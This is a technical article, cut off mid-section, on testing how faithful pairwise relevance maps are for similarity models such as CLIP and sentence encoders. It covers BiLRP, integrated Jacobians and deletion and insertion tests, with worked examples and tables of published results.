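# Testing the faithfulness of pairwise explanations for similarity models

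## Similarity models, pairwise relevance maps and faithfulness

A similarity model is a machine learning model that scores how alike two inputs are. The inputs may be two sentences, two photographs, or a photograph and a caption. Document search relies heavily on such models, and *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) also lists text classification, topic modelling and the retrieval of evidence for large language models as uses. The score alone does not explain why two inputs match, so several methods divide it among pairs of features, one from each input, such as two words, or a patch of an image and a word of its caption. This division can look convincing even when it is wrong, so researchers also need tests that compare it with what the model computes.

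### From two embeddings to a map of pairs

An encoder, in practice almost always a neural network, turns each input into a list of numbers, its embedding. If φ(x) is the embedding of the first input and φ(x′) that of the second, the similarity score is usually their dot product:

y(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

The dot product multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results. Many models use the cosine instead, which also divides by the embeddings' vector lengths. Some models run both inputs through the same encoder, while dual encoders such as CLIP use a separate one for each input. CLIP is a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits an image.

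The usual explanation for a model with a single input, such as an image classifier, is a heatmap with one relevance value per feature. Similarity models can also be explained this way, which is called a first-order explanation. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes relevance for the words of a search query while the documents stay fixed, then for the words of each document while the query stays fixed. This gives a separate heatmap for each text but doesn't show which query words relate to which document words. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) object that first-order explanations don't capture how the score arises. Each term of a dot product multiplies a number from one input by a number from the other, so the score depends on combinations of features.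 A second-order explanation therefore gives a relevance value to each pair of features, one from each input.

With a linear encoder, which only multiplies its input by a matrix W, the split into pairs is exact. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from this case and rewrite the score as

y(x, x′) = Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xᵢ x′ⱼ

where xᵢ is the value of feature i in the first input, x′ⱼ the value of feature j in the second, and wᵢ the column of W that belongs to feature i. Each term involves one feature from each side. Arranged in a matrix, with the features of the first input as rows and those of the second as columns, the terms form the pairwise relevance map, R.

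An invented model with two-number word vectors makes this concrete. Let "dogs" be (2, 0), "chase" (0, 1), "cats" (1, 0), "puppies" (2, 1) and "sleep" (0, −1), and let a sentence's embedding be the sum of its words. "Dogs chase cats" has the embedding (3, 1), "puppies sleep" has (2, 0), and their dot product is 6. R contains the dot product of each word in the first sentence with each word in the second:

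| | puppies | sleep | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| chase | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| cats | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Column sum | 7 | −1 | 6 |

Summing the rows and columns of R gives each word's marginal relevance, which reduces R to one heatmap per sentence. "Chase" is in two non-zero pairs, one that raises the score and one that lowers it, but its marginal relevance is 0, so it would look irrelevant on a heatmap of the first sentence.

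In this example, dividing every entry by the product of the two embeddings' lengths gives a map that sums to the cosine, about 0.95. But removing a word changes the length of an embedding. With "cats" removed, the map predicts a cosine of 0.63, while the model returns 0.89.

### How R is obtained in practice

Deep encoders are not linear, so a word's contribution depends on the words around it, and the score no longer has one obvious split. Four approaches to splitting it matter for the tests.

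Hessian × Product replaces the fixed weight wᵢ · wⱼ in the linear formula with the second derivative of the score with respect to features i and j, which measures how strongly the two features interact in their effect on the score. Rᵢⱼ is this derivative times xᵢ x′ⱼ, so a pair receives a large value only if both features are present and their interaction affects the score. Eberle and colleagues use the method as a baseline because derivatives become noisy in deep networks.

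BiLRP, which the same paper introduced, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from a network's output and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features. BiLRP runs LRP on each dimension m of the embedding separately. This yields one heatmap for the first input, with values Rᵢₘ, and one for the second, with values R′ⱼₘ. The method multiplies the two heatmaps and adds up the products over all dimensions:

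Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ Rᵢₘ R′ⱼₘ

A pair therefore scores high when its two features contribute to the same dimensions of the embedding. A parameter γ gives extra weight to positive connections in the network, and γ = 0 gives the same result as Hessian × Product. The amount of computation grows with the number of dimensions. For VGG-16, an image classification network, Eberle and colleagues first projected the features down to 100 dimensions.

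Integrated Jacobians, the method of Moeller and colleagues, compare each input with an uninformative reference: a black image, or a sequence of padding tokens in place of a caption. The method divides up the following quantity, where a and b are the inputs and r and s their references:

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, s) + f(r, s)

A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each embedding dimension with respect to each input feature. The method averages each encoder's Jacobian over points on a straight line from the reference to the input, multiplies the two averaged tables, and scales the entry for each feature pair by the distances of the two features from their reference values. Apart from numerical error, the entries of R sum to the quantity above. They sum to the score itself only if the references have a similarity near zero with everything. Opitz and colleagues show a map for two sentences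 with a score of 0.618, where using 50 points on the line left an error of 0.001. They add that the model must be fine-tuned to guarantee an exact sum, and that the sum is approximate for an off-the-shelf model.

The fourth approach needs only the model's inputs and outputs. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) mask random subsets of image patches and caption tokens and record the cosine for each masked image-caption pair. They then use weighted least squares to approximate each score as the sum of a constant, one value for each patch or token still present, and one value for each pair of these features still present. Because the two encoders work independently, m masked images and m masked captions give m² scores. The method, called FIxLIP, also assigns values to pairs within the image or within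 the caption. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, of which only the 5,880 that join a patch to a token correspond to R.

These methods estimate different quantities. Hessian × Product describes how the score responds near the actual inputs, integrated Jacobians describe a difference from two references, and FIxLIP describes average effects over many masks. Two maps can therefore disagree even when both are computed correctly. Opitz and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is guaranteed to be faithful and that users should treat each map as one piece of evidence.

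### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, and plausible if it agrees with what a person expects. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for strictly separating the two because many papers measured one and reported the other. They tied faithfulness to the model's "true reasoning process". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, tie it to the model's behaviour on a particular input, which is closer to what a test can observe.

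Suppose a model gives two photographs of horses a high similarity score because both have the same agency's watermark in a corner. If the watermark is painted over in both pictures, the score collapses. A faithful map therefore assigns its largest value to the pairing of the two watermarks. Someone who knows that both pictures show horses would call that map wrong and think a map linking the two horses looked right, even though the second map would misrepresent why the model gave the high score.

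Such cases occur in practice. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) found that a single-input classifier gave high relevance to a watermark in the bottom left corner for the class "horse". *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) applied BiLRP to pairs of images. For two photographs of garbage trucks, the map for CLIP linked a text logo in the lower left corner of one to the same kind of logo in the other. For PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, the similarity between chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from text annotations on the scans.

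Kauffmann and colleagues also tested the logo's influence without relying on the map. They trained a classifier for eight kinds of truck on CLIP's embeddings, then put a logo on every test image so that its presence no longer indicated the class. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. This is good evidence that logos influence the embeddings, but weaker evidence for the map entry that joins one logo to the other, because a logo can shift an embedding without matching anything in a second picture.

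On the garbage trucks, two other image models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself. If BiLRP is right about all three models, the correct map depends on the model as well as the photographs, so no single human annotation of "what these pictures share" could be correct for every model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the general rule that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-provided labels. Anyone who could tell by looking whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map.

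Some measurements support the rule, though they come from language models with first-order explanations. *ICE* (2026) measured how far the words selected by explanations overlapped with those marked by human annotators, and correlated this overlap with a perturbation-based measure of faithfulness. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the test could have missed a correlation weaker than roughly 0.14, but not a strong one.

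The distinction also affects how to read a surprising map. Eberle and colleagues report a pair of photographs in which BiLRP connected a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head, and another in which it attributed the similarity to a small white calf rather than the two large animals. The model may have worked this way, or the explanation may be wrong, and inspecting the photographs cannot show which. The same distinction matters when maps agree with human attention. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses integrated Jacobians on CLIP to model where people look. Success at that task is evidence that the maps resemble human attention, but it does not show whether they are faithful to CLIP.

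Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation is simpler than the model and loses information. They call for grading how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than labeling it faithful or unfaithful.

### The deletion and insertion test for one input

The most common way to measure faithfulness without human labels is to change the input and measure how the output changes. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) did this by disturbing the regions of an image one after another, most relevant first, and measuring the area over the resulting curve. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the test the form that most later work uses. Its aim was to avoid judging explanations by their plausibility to people. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath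 it, and comparing its explanation with a hand-drawn box around the car would then penalise the explanation for correctly marking the road.

The deletion test uses a heatmap to rank the features from most to least relevant. It removes them in that order, a few at a time, and runs the classifier after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability against the fraction of features removed. If the highest-ranked features are the ones the classifier depends on, the probability drops early and the score is low.

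Suppose an image of a goldfish has four regions and the classifier initially gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.8. One heatmap ranks the fish first, and removing the regions in that order gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area under straight lines through these points is 0.175. Another heatmap ranks the regions in reverse, with the fish last, and the probabilities are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0. The area is now 0.625, so the first heatmap scores clearly better because its area is smaller.

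The insertion test starts with an image stripped of detail, restores the features from most to least relevant, and again measures the area under the curve. Unlike in the deletion test, a large area is good. On ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727 for their own method. For Grad-CAM, an older method that uses the network's gradients, they report 0.123 and 0.677.

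The value that replaces a removed feature affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred image, because the classifier may label an oval region on a blank canvas as a balloon. In text, the choice between deleting and replacing words can change whether explanations are judged faithful. *ICE* rated explanations for a Llama-3.2 model as faithful, at 86.4%, when it deleted words, and as worse than uninformative, at 42.6%, when it used replacement text.

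The test also favours methods that measure relevance against a baseline value, because it replaces features with fill-in values, which is usually a large change. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) used a version that removes features in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measures the area between the two curves. This version rated the plain gradient of a linear model hardly better than random numbers, although that gradient describes exactly how the model responds to small changes. The test also ignores the size of the relevance values and uses only their order.

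Other criteria test different claims. For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked words, and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those words. A third measure, infidelity, compares the change an explanation predicts with the actual change. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A result on one criterion therefore applies only to that criterion, and whoever reports it has to explain why the criterion suits the intended use.

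The procedure does not require a class probability. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends it to models that return any real number, so it also applies to similarity scores. One can hold the second photograph fixed, delete regions of the first and plot the score, but this checks a ranking of single features, while R describes pairs of features.

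## Why tests for single-input heatmaps do not carry over

For a similarity model, the deletion test can remove features from one input while the other stays intact (one-sided perturbation) or from both inputs at once (joint perturbation). One-sided perturbation gives some wrong maps the same result as the right one. Joint perturbation can distinguish them from the right one, but the similarity score of two damaged inputs is harder to interpret than a classifier's output for one damaged image.

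### Maps with the same row and column sums

Take two photographs that each show a dog and a ball, and an invented model that adds 2 to the score for every object present in both:

y = 2·m₁·m₁′ + 2·m₂·m₂′

Here m₁ is 1 if the first photograph contains the dog and 0 if not, m₂ is defined the same way for the ball, and m₁′ and m₂′ are the corresponding values for the second photograph. When all four are 1, the score is 4. The table compares three candidate maps for this score.

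| | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with dog | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog with ball | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ball with dog | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ball with ball | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Every row sum and column sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Predicted score if only the dogs remain | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Map A is correct. Map B matches the dog in each photograph with the ball in the other, and map C spreads the score evenly over all four pairs. If someone paints over the dog in the first photograph only, the true score falls from 4 to 2. All three maps give this drop, because removing the dog removes its whole row and every row sums to 2. The same holds for the ball, and for either object in the second photograph. Checking that the entries add up to the score doesn't distinguish the maps either, since all three total 4.

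The maps differ only when both photographs change. If only the dogs remain, the true score is 2, and only map A predicts it.

The same limit applies to maps of any size. Let S be the set of features that remain in the first input while the second stays intact. For this case, the map predicts

Σ_{i∈S} Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ

which is the sum of the marginal relevances of the features in S, so it makes no difference how the relevance is distributed within a row. A map with n rows and n′ columns has n·n′ entries, but its row and column sums contain only n + n′ − 1 independent numbers. For an image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens, that is 225 numbers for 5,880 entries. The other 5,655 degrees of freedom have no effect on any one-sided test, even if the tester runs it in both directions.

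This failure also occurs outside invented examples. Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching digits in two sequences and compared several explanation methods on it. The simplest, which they call "Saliency", sets Rᵢⱼ to (xᵢ x′ⱼ)². This is one heatmap multiplied by another, so, like map C, it contains no information about which feature matches which. It did not distinguish matching digits from non-matching ones.

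One-sided changes are still used to explain similarity. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) rate concepts, which are directions in the embedding that stand for a visual property such as a texture or a type of object. They remove a concept from one of the two embeddings at a time and add the two drops in similarity. When similarity is a dot product, this rating equals the concept's row sum plus its column sum in a map of concept pairs.

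To check these ratings, they removed shared concepts from one image in each of 3,000 pairs. The cosine fell in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on how much the two images differed. The drop is good evidence that the concepts contribute to the score, which is what the method is meant to show. It would be weak evidence for a pairwise map, because the cosine would also fall if the concept in one image matched a different concept in the other.

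### Deleting a pair removes two features

Testing an individual entry of R therefore requires joint perturbation, but a pair cannot be deleted on its own. Deleting a patch and a token removes every entry in the patch's row and the token's column, n + n′ − 1 in total. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, that is 225 of the 5,880 entries, and 224 of them belong to other pairs.

The other entries can easily dominate the result. In the earlier example of "dogs chase cats" and "puppies sleep", deleting both words of a pair lowers the score of 6 as follows:

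| Deleted words | Entry in R | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, puppies | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| cats, puppies | 2 | −1 | 7 |
| chase, puppies | 1 | 0 | 6 |

All three drops are large because each deletion removes "puppies", whose column sums to 7. A test that required each drop to equal the pair's entry would reject an exactly correct map, and one based only on the order of the drops couldn't distinguish the first two pairs.

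The problem grows as the test moves down the ranking. If the ten highest-ranked pairs have no patch or token in common, deleting them removes 2,160 entries, or 37% of the map. After thirty such pairs the caption is empty, and the ranking of the remaining pairs can no longer meaningfully affect the curve. If the top pairs share features, some steps remove only one new feature or none. Deleting the same number of pairs can then remove very different amounts of input for two different explanations.

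*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) addresses this last difficulty. It compares explanations that rate single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer text spans, and sets a threshold for each text so that all three kinds mask the same number of tokens. The comparison is fairer because an explanation no longer gains an advantage by masking more text. However, masking the two tokens in a pair still removes every other pair that contains either token, so the test does not isolate the pair.

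Restoring features is more selective than deleting them. Restoring one patch and one word to two blank inputs brings back only one entry of R. If the encoders are linear and the blank adds nothing to the embedding, the score would equal that entry. The sufficiency test in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is similar. It keeps the tokens of the top-ranked pair, masks all others, and adds one more pair at each step.

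But the selectivity disappears quickly. Restoring ten patches and ten words brings back 100 entries, only ten of which the explanation selected. The test is most selective in the early steps, when nearly the whole input consists of fill-in values. The mixed difference, explained in a later section, isolates a pair by combining four scores, but some of those scores also come from inputs with fill-in values.

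### Two blank inputs can look alike

The deletion test for a classifier relies on the probability of the predicted class falling as the image loses its content, but a similarity score may not fall. Suppose two photographs of the same size go through the same encoder. Replacing every pixel in both with the same grey makes them identical, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1, the highest possible value, whatever the photographs showed.

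A small example shows how this distorts the curve. Suppose an encoder returns (0, 0, 0, 1) for a completely grey image, and each visible feature adds to that vector. Two photographs have the embeddings (3, 1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1, 1). The 3 comes from a feature they share, the second and third numbers come from features that only one of them has, and the last number comes from the grey fill-in. The table shows the effect of removing features in the order given by a correct ranking, starting with the shared feature. Its last column rescales the cosine so that the intact pair is at 100% and the blank pair at 0%.

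| Removed so far | Dot product | Cosine | Rescaled cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.91 | 100% |
| The shared feature, from both images | 1 | 0.50 | 550% |
| Also the first image's own feature | 1 | 0.71 | 322% |
| Everything | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

The cosine falls to 0.50 when the shared feature disappears, as it should, and then rises to 1.00 as the images lose the features that distinguish them. With three equal steps, the area under the curve is 0.72. A bad ranking that removes the shared feature last gives 0.97. The correct ranking still scores better, but anyone who expects the curve to end near zero would consider 0.72 a poor result.

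*Normalised curves.* Rescaling each curve between its two end points is a common way to make different inputs comparable. Baniecki and colleagues do this for CLIP, with the intact image-caption pair at 100% and the fully masked pair at 0%. Rescaling works if the intact pair scores well above the blank pair. In the example the blank pair scores higher, which inverts the scale, so removing the shared feature raises the curve to 550%. The area under the rescaled curve is 3.07 for the correct ranking and 0.34 for the bad one, and because a smaller area is better in a deletion test, the bad ranking would win. Anyone who normalises should therefore also report the scores of the intact and blank pairs.

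This problem is less likely with an image and a caption, because they go through different encoders and there is no particular reason for their blank versions to match. Baniecki and colleagues remove image patches by setting them to zero after the usual colour normalisation, which is equivalent to replacing them with an average colour. For captions, they use the attention mask, which makes the encoder ignore chosen tokens, and leave the start, end and padding tokens in place. They also checked that the score of a fully masked pair stays roughly constant across captions of different lengths.

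That check makes the end points of different curves comparable, but it does not make the blank pair a natural zero. In one of their examples, they masked the faces of a man and a child but kept the words for both in the caption, and the pair scored lower than a completely blank one. A mismatch between what remains in the two inputs can therefore push the score below zero on the normalised scale.

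In the example, the first step of the curve is informative and the later ones are misleading, so a tester could stop early, before the inputs are mostly blank. FIxLIP does something similar with a parameter p, the probability that each feature stays visible. At p = 0.7, a random mask hides about 68 of the 226 patches and tokens in the larger example, and almost never blanks the whole pair. Baniecki and colleagues found that p = 0.7 gave better results over the first half of the deletion curve, and p = 0.3 over the second half.

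Staying close to the original inputs limits what the test can measure. At p = 0.7, only 9% of masks remove both members of a given pair, so there are fewer observations of what happens without either. Stopping early also leaves most of the ranking untested. The tester should fix the stopping point in advance, since different explanation methods may score best at different points.

In the example, the dot product falls from 10 to 1 and stays there. The drop of 9 is the contribution of the shared feature, 3 × 3, and the remaining 1 comes from the fill-in. The cosine rises because it divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings, which shrink until only the fill-in's contribution is left.

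This is a cleaner test if the model uses the dot product. If it uses the cosine, the tester has replaced the model's actual score with a different one, and a map that is faithful to one score may not be faithful to the other. The remedy also requires the blank input to have a short embedding. A trained encoder may return a long embedding for a grey image, which would leave a large constant.

*Different fill-ins for the two inputs.* If one photograph is filled with grey and the other with a different colour or texture, the two blank inputs are no longer identical. Their cosine would be 0 instead of 1 if their embeddings were at right angles, but different fill-ins don't guarantee this, since an encoder may give all featureless images similar embeddings. A tester would have to measure the similarity of the blanks for each model, and also swap the two fill-ins to see if the result changes.

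### How encoders respond to fill-in values

Researchers noticed the effect of fill-in values on CLIP when they used it for segmentation, the task of labelling each region of an image. *A Simple Baseline for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Pre-trained Vision-language Model* (2021) compared leaving the background around a region in place with replacing it with a fixed value, a learned value or a mask token. The choice could greatly affect performance.

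*Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP* (2022) describes a problem with blanking out parts of an image. CLIP cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token, and blank patches produce tokens that do not occur in natural images. The paper's remedy is to learn replacement tokens without changing CLIP's weights. This suits segmentation, where the aim is a correct label, but in a faithfulness test, a replacement that improves the model's answers could hide the effect of removing part of the image.

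Roberts and colleagues more recently found that the least disruptive fill-in depends on the encoder. They built collages of four small pictures, replaced one with black, grey, white, its average colour, a heavy blur or random values, and measured how far the embedding moved from those of ordinary collages. Lower values in the table mean that the altered image still resembled ordinary data to the encoder. The last column gives the result for their proposed method, which removes a concept directly from the embedding.

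| Encoder | Grey | Heavy blur | Random | Concept removed from embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| DINOv2 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 1.71 | 0.65 |
| DINOv3 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 1.89 | 0.84 |
| ResNet50 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.08 | 0.86 |
| SigLIP | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.55 | 1.08 |
| ViT | 1.22 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 0.76 |

Heavy blur was the best of the six fill-ins for both DINO models and the worst for ConvNeXt and ViT. Random values were the worst for four encoders but tied for best on ViT. No fill-in came first on more than two of the six encoders, so a fill-in justified for one model may not suit another.

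Editing the embedding gave lower values for every encoder, but it only tests how the score depends on a direction in the embedding. The entries of R refer to patches or words, so testing them requires changing the input. The measurements also involve only one altered image at a time. For joint perturbation, we need to know how much the similarity of two images increases when both contain the same fill-in.

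Work on classifiers shows how such an effect can build up. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible. Masked scans shifted systematically towards the same class, and the bias generally grew with the fraction of the input removed. The authors measure this bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and intact inputs.

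A similarity model has no classes to count, but a comparable check seems possible. One could mask random parts of many unrelated pairs and plot the average similarity score against the fraction masked. If the average rises, the fill-in itself is adding similarity. This proposal is an inference from the classifier results, and the check would need to be run separately for each model and fill-in.

The correction that Sridhar and colleagues propose is harder to transfer to pairs. They add a linear layer to the classifier's outputs and train it to give a masked input the class that the model predicted for the intact one. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the input removed. The same kind of layer, trained to restore the score of an intact pair, could learn to cancel the drop that a deletion test is supposed to measure.

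### Masks leave traces

A mask also carries information through its shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) studied this in image classifiers. It started from a version of the deletion test that retrains the classifier on the altered images, so that the fill-in is familiar. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, and the test replaces the object with a plain patch. The retrained classifier can then infer the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy does not drop and the test scores the good heatmap poorly.

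They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and z the image after the fill-in:

I(z; C) = I(z; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | z)

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which largely determines the retrained classifier's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information the image gives about the class when the mask is already known, which is the part the test should measure. The second term is the information the mask gives on its own. The third is the information the mask would still add when the altered image is already known. With a solid fill-in, the mask is plainly visible in the image, so the third term is close to zero and barely offsets the second.

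The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another network that learned to tell replaced pixels from original ones made almost no errors when the fill-in was fixed.

The ROAD (Remove and Debias) method makes the replaced pixels harder to recognise. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, it solves for all of them together.

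To see whether this helped, they ranked eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant. With a fixed fill-in, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated, whether the model was retrained (−0.01) or not (0.01). One method came last in the first ranking and first in the second. With the new fill-in, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

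The results without retraining matter most for similarity models, since a tester normally leaves the model unchanged. A fixed model cannot have learned which mask shapes go with which class, yet the two removal orders disagreed just as badly. The fill-in must therefore affect the test even without retraining. Rong and colleagues also point out that full agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

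In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) examined how much the choice of fill-in can change the outcome. They ranked the same explanation methods in 40 set-ups, which combined five fill-ins, four region sizes and two classifiers. Removing the most influential regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, with the most influential regions removed first, Integrated Gradients (the single-input relative of integrated Jacobians) came first when pieces of other training images filled the gaps, but last when a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, filled them. A researcher could therefore make a preferred method win by choosing a suitable set-up.

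The classifiers also responded differently to the same fill-in. Two versions of ResNet50 had the same architecture but were trained differently. One version's confidence dropped quickly when plain patches covered the image, while the other still recognised heavily covered images because it had been trained to ignore plain patches. People cannot tell by looking at a masked image how much it disrupts a given model.

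Blücher and colleagues recommend measuring the area between the curves for the two removal orders, as Iselborn and colleagues do in their version of the test. This reduced the number of rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining differences were among neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The measure also gives a sensible result in the example with the grey images. The area under the curve is 0.97 when the shared feature is removed last and 0.72 when it is removed first, so the correct ranking scores 0.25, while a random one would score 0 on average. However, a ranking can be wrong even if it is the same across fill-ins, and subtracting the curves does not help separate maps A, B and C in a one-sided test.

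Masks may cause a further problem for similarity models, though this is an inference, since both studies concern classifiers. The shape of a mask helps a classifier only if it is related to a class, but it may help a similarity model just by appearing in both inputs. Suppose a tester uses grey rectangles to cover the watermarks in the earlier horse photographs, which are in the same corner of each image. If the encoder responds to the rectangles, they form a new matching pair, and the score may hardly fall. The test would then count against a map that correctly attributed the high score to the watermarks.

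The same could happen in text if a tester replaces words in both sentences with the same placeholder, because the sentences then share a new word. Realistic replacements do not remove the risk. Blücher and colleagues note that natural-looking fill-ins add content of their own, which can shift a classifier's prediction towards another class. If a diffusion model replaces the horses in two photographs with grass, the two patches of grass may match.

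A control experiment could measure the effect by masking randomly chosen regions of equal size in two unrelated photographs. The masks would have the same shape and position in half of the trials and different ones in the other half. If the similarity scores are higher when the masks coincide, the model is matching the masks, and the difference shows how much of a deletion result this matching could account for.

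## Deleting and restoring features in one or both inputs

In published tests of this kind, the tester uses the explanation to choose features, removes or restores them in one or both inputs, and runs the model again. What the result can show about R depends on whether the tester chooses features using R's individual entries or only its row and column sums. Several procedures use only the sums, including one that changes both inputs.

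### Restoring the words of one sentence

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted BiLRP to Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They tested the resulting maps with a version of the insertion test:

1. Compute R for two sentences and add up its values over the second sentence. This leaves one relevance value for each token (a word or part of a word) of the first.
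2. Replace every token of the first sentence with a fill-in token.
3. Restore the tokens from most to least relevant, 4% of the sentence at a time.
4. After each step, measure the Euclidean distance between the embedding of the partly restored sentence and that of the original.
5. Compute the area under the curve, repeat the procedure with the two sentences swapped, and average the results over all pairs.

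A good ranking brings the embedding close to the original early, so a smaller area is better. The fill-in was the mask token for the three BERT-type models. SGPT has no mask token, so its fill-in was a token that stands for a space.

The test covered 1,379 sentence pairs from STSb, a collection of captions, headlines and forum posts, and 100 pairs from BIOSSES, a biomedical collection. The smaller set is called SICK once in the paper's appendix but BIOSSES in the results table, and BIOSSES has exactly 100 pairs. BERT and mBERT are general language models, while SBERT and SGPT were also trained on similarity. The "token embeddings" column shows a simple baseline that compares the tokens' embeddings directly.

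| Dataset and model | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STSb, BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| STSb, mBERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| STSb, SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| STSb, SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |
| BIOSSES, BERT | 9.63 | 9.66 | 9.72 | 7.55 |
| BIOSSES, mBERT | 6.58 | 6.38 | 6.42 | 5.34 |
| BIOSSES, SBERT | 15.59 | 15.43 | 15.77 | 13.36 |
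| BIOSSES, SGPT | 23.67 | 23.29 | 23.30 | 22.28 |

BiLRP has the smallest area in every row, and the difference from each alternative is statistically significant at the 5% level. On STSb, its area is 24% smaller than that of a random order for BERT, but only 7% smaller for SGPT. Hessian × Product does no better than a random order for BERT and SBERT on either dataset. Areas can be compared only within a row, because the distances depend on how long a model's embeddings are.

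These results concern the marginal relevance of the words. The procedure's first step discards the pairing, so maps A and B in the dog-and-ball example would get the same area. Vasileiou and Eberle acknowledge that they adapted a heatmap test in this way, and they examine the pairs separately with an artificial task.

The procedure also never measures the similarity score. The second sentence influences the ranking, but the distance compares two versions of the first sentence. For a dot product, the following inequality links the distance to the score:

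|φ(x_S) · φ(x′) − φ(x) · φ(x′)| ≤ ‖φ(x_S) − φ(x)‖ · ‖φ(x′)‖

Here x_S is the partly restored sentence, and double bars denote vector length. If the distance is small, the score must be close to its original value. The reverse does not hold, because a word can move the embedding far in a direction that does not affect the score.

In the earlier example of "dogs chase cats" and "puppies sleep", the correct order by marginal relevance is "dogs", "cats", "chase". Suppose masked words add nothing to the embedding. After "dogs", restoring either "cats" or "chase" reduces the distance to 1, but "cats" brings the score to its full value of 6 while "chase" leaves it at 4. The test gives both orders the same area, although only one reflects the score. A method could therefore do well on the test by ignoring the second sentence and ranking words by their influence on the first sentence's embedding.

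### Measuring the score while the partner stays intact

Recording the similarity score after each step removes this weakness. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) introduced such a test for pairs of images, called conditional evaluation. Moeller and colleagues applied it to CLIP by deleting and restoring either image patches or caption tokens while leaving the other input intact.

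Ranking the patches requires a single value for each, so the explanation is again reduced to one heatmap per input. The table gives the areas for a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public dataset, and fine-tuned on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The test pairs also came from MS COCO.

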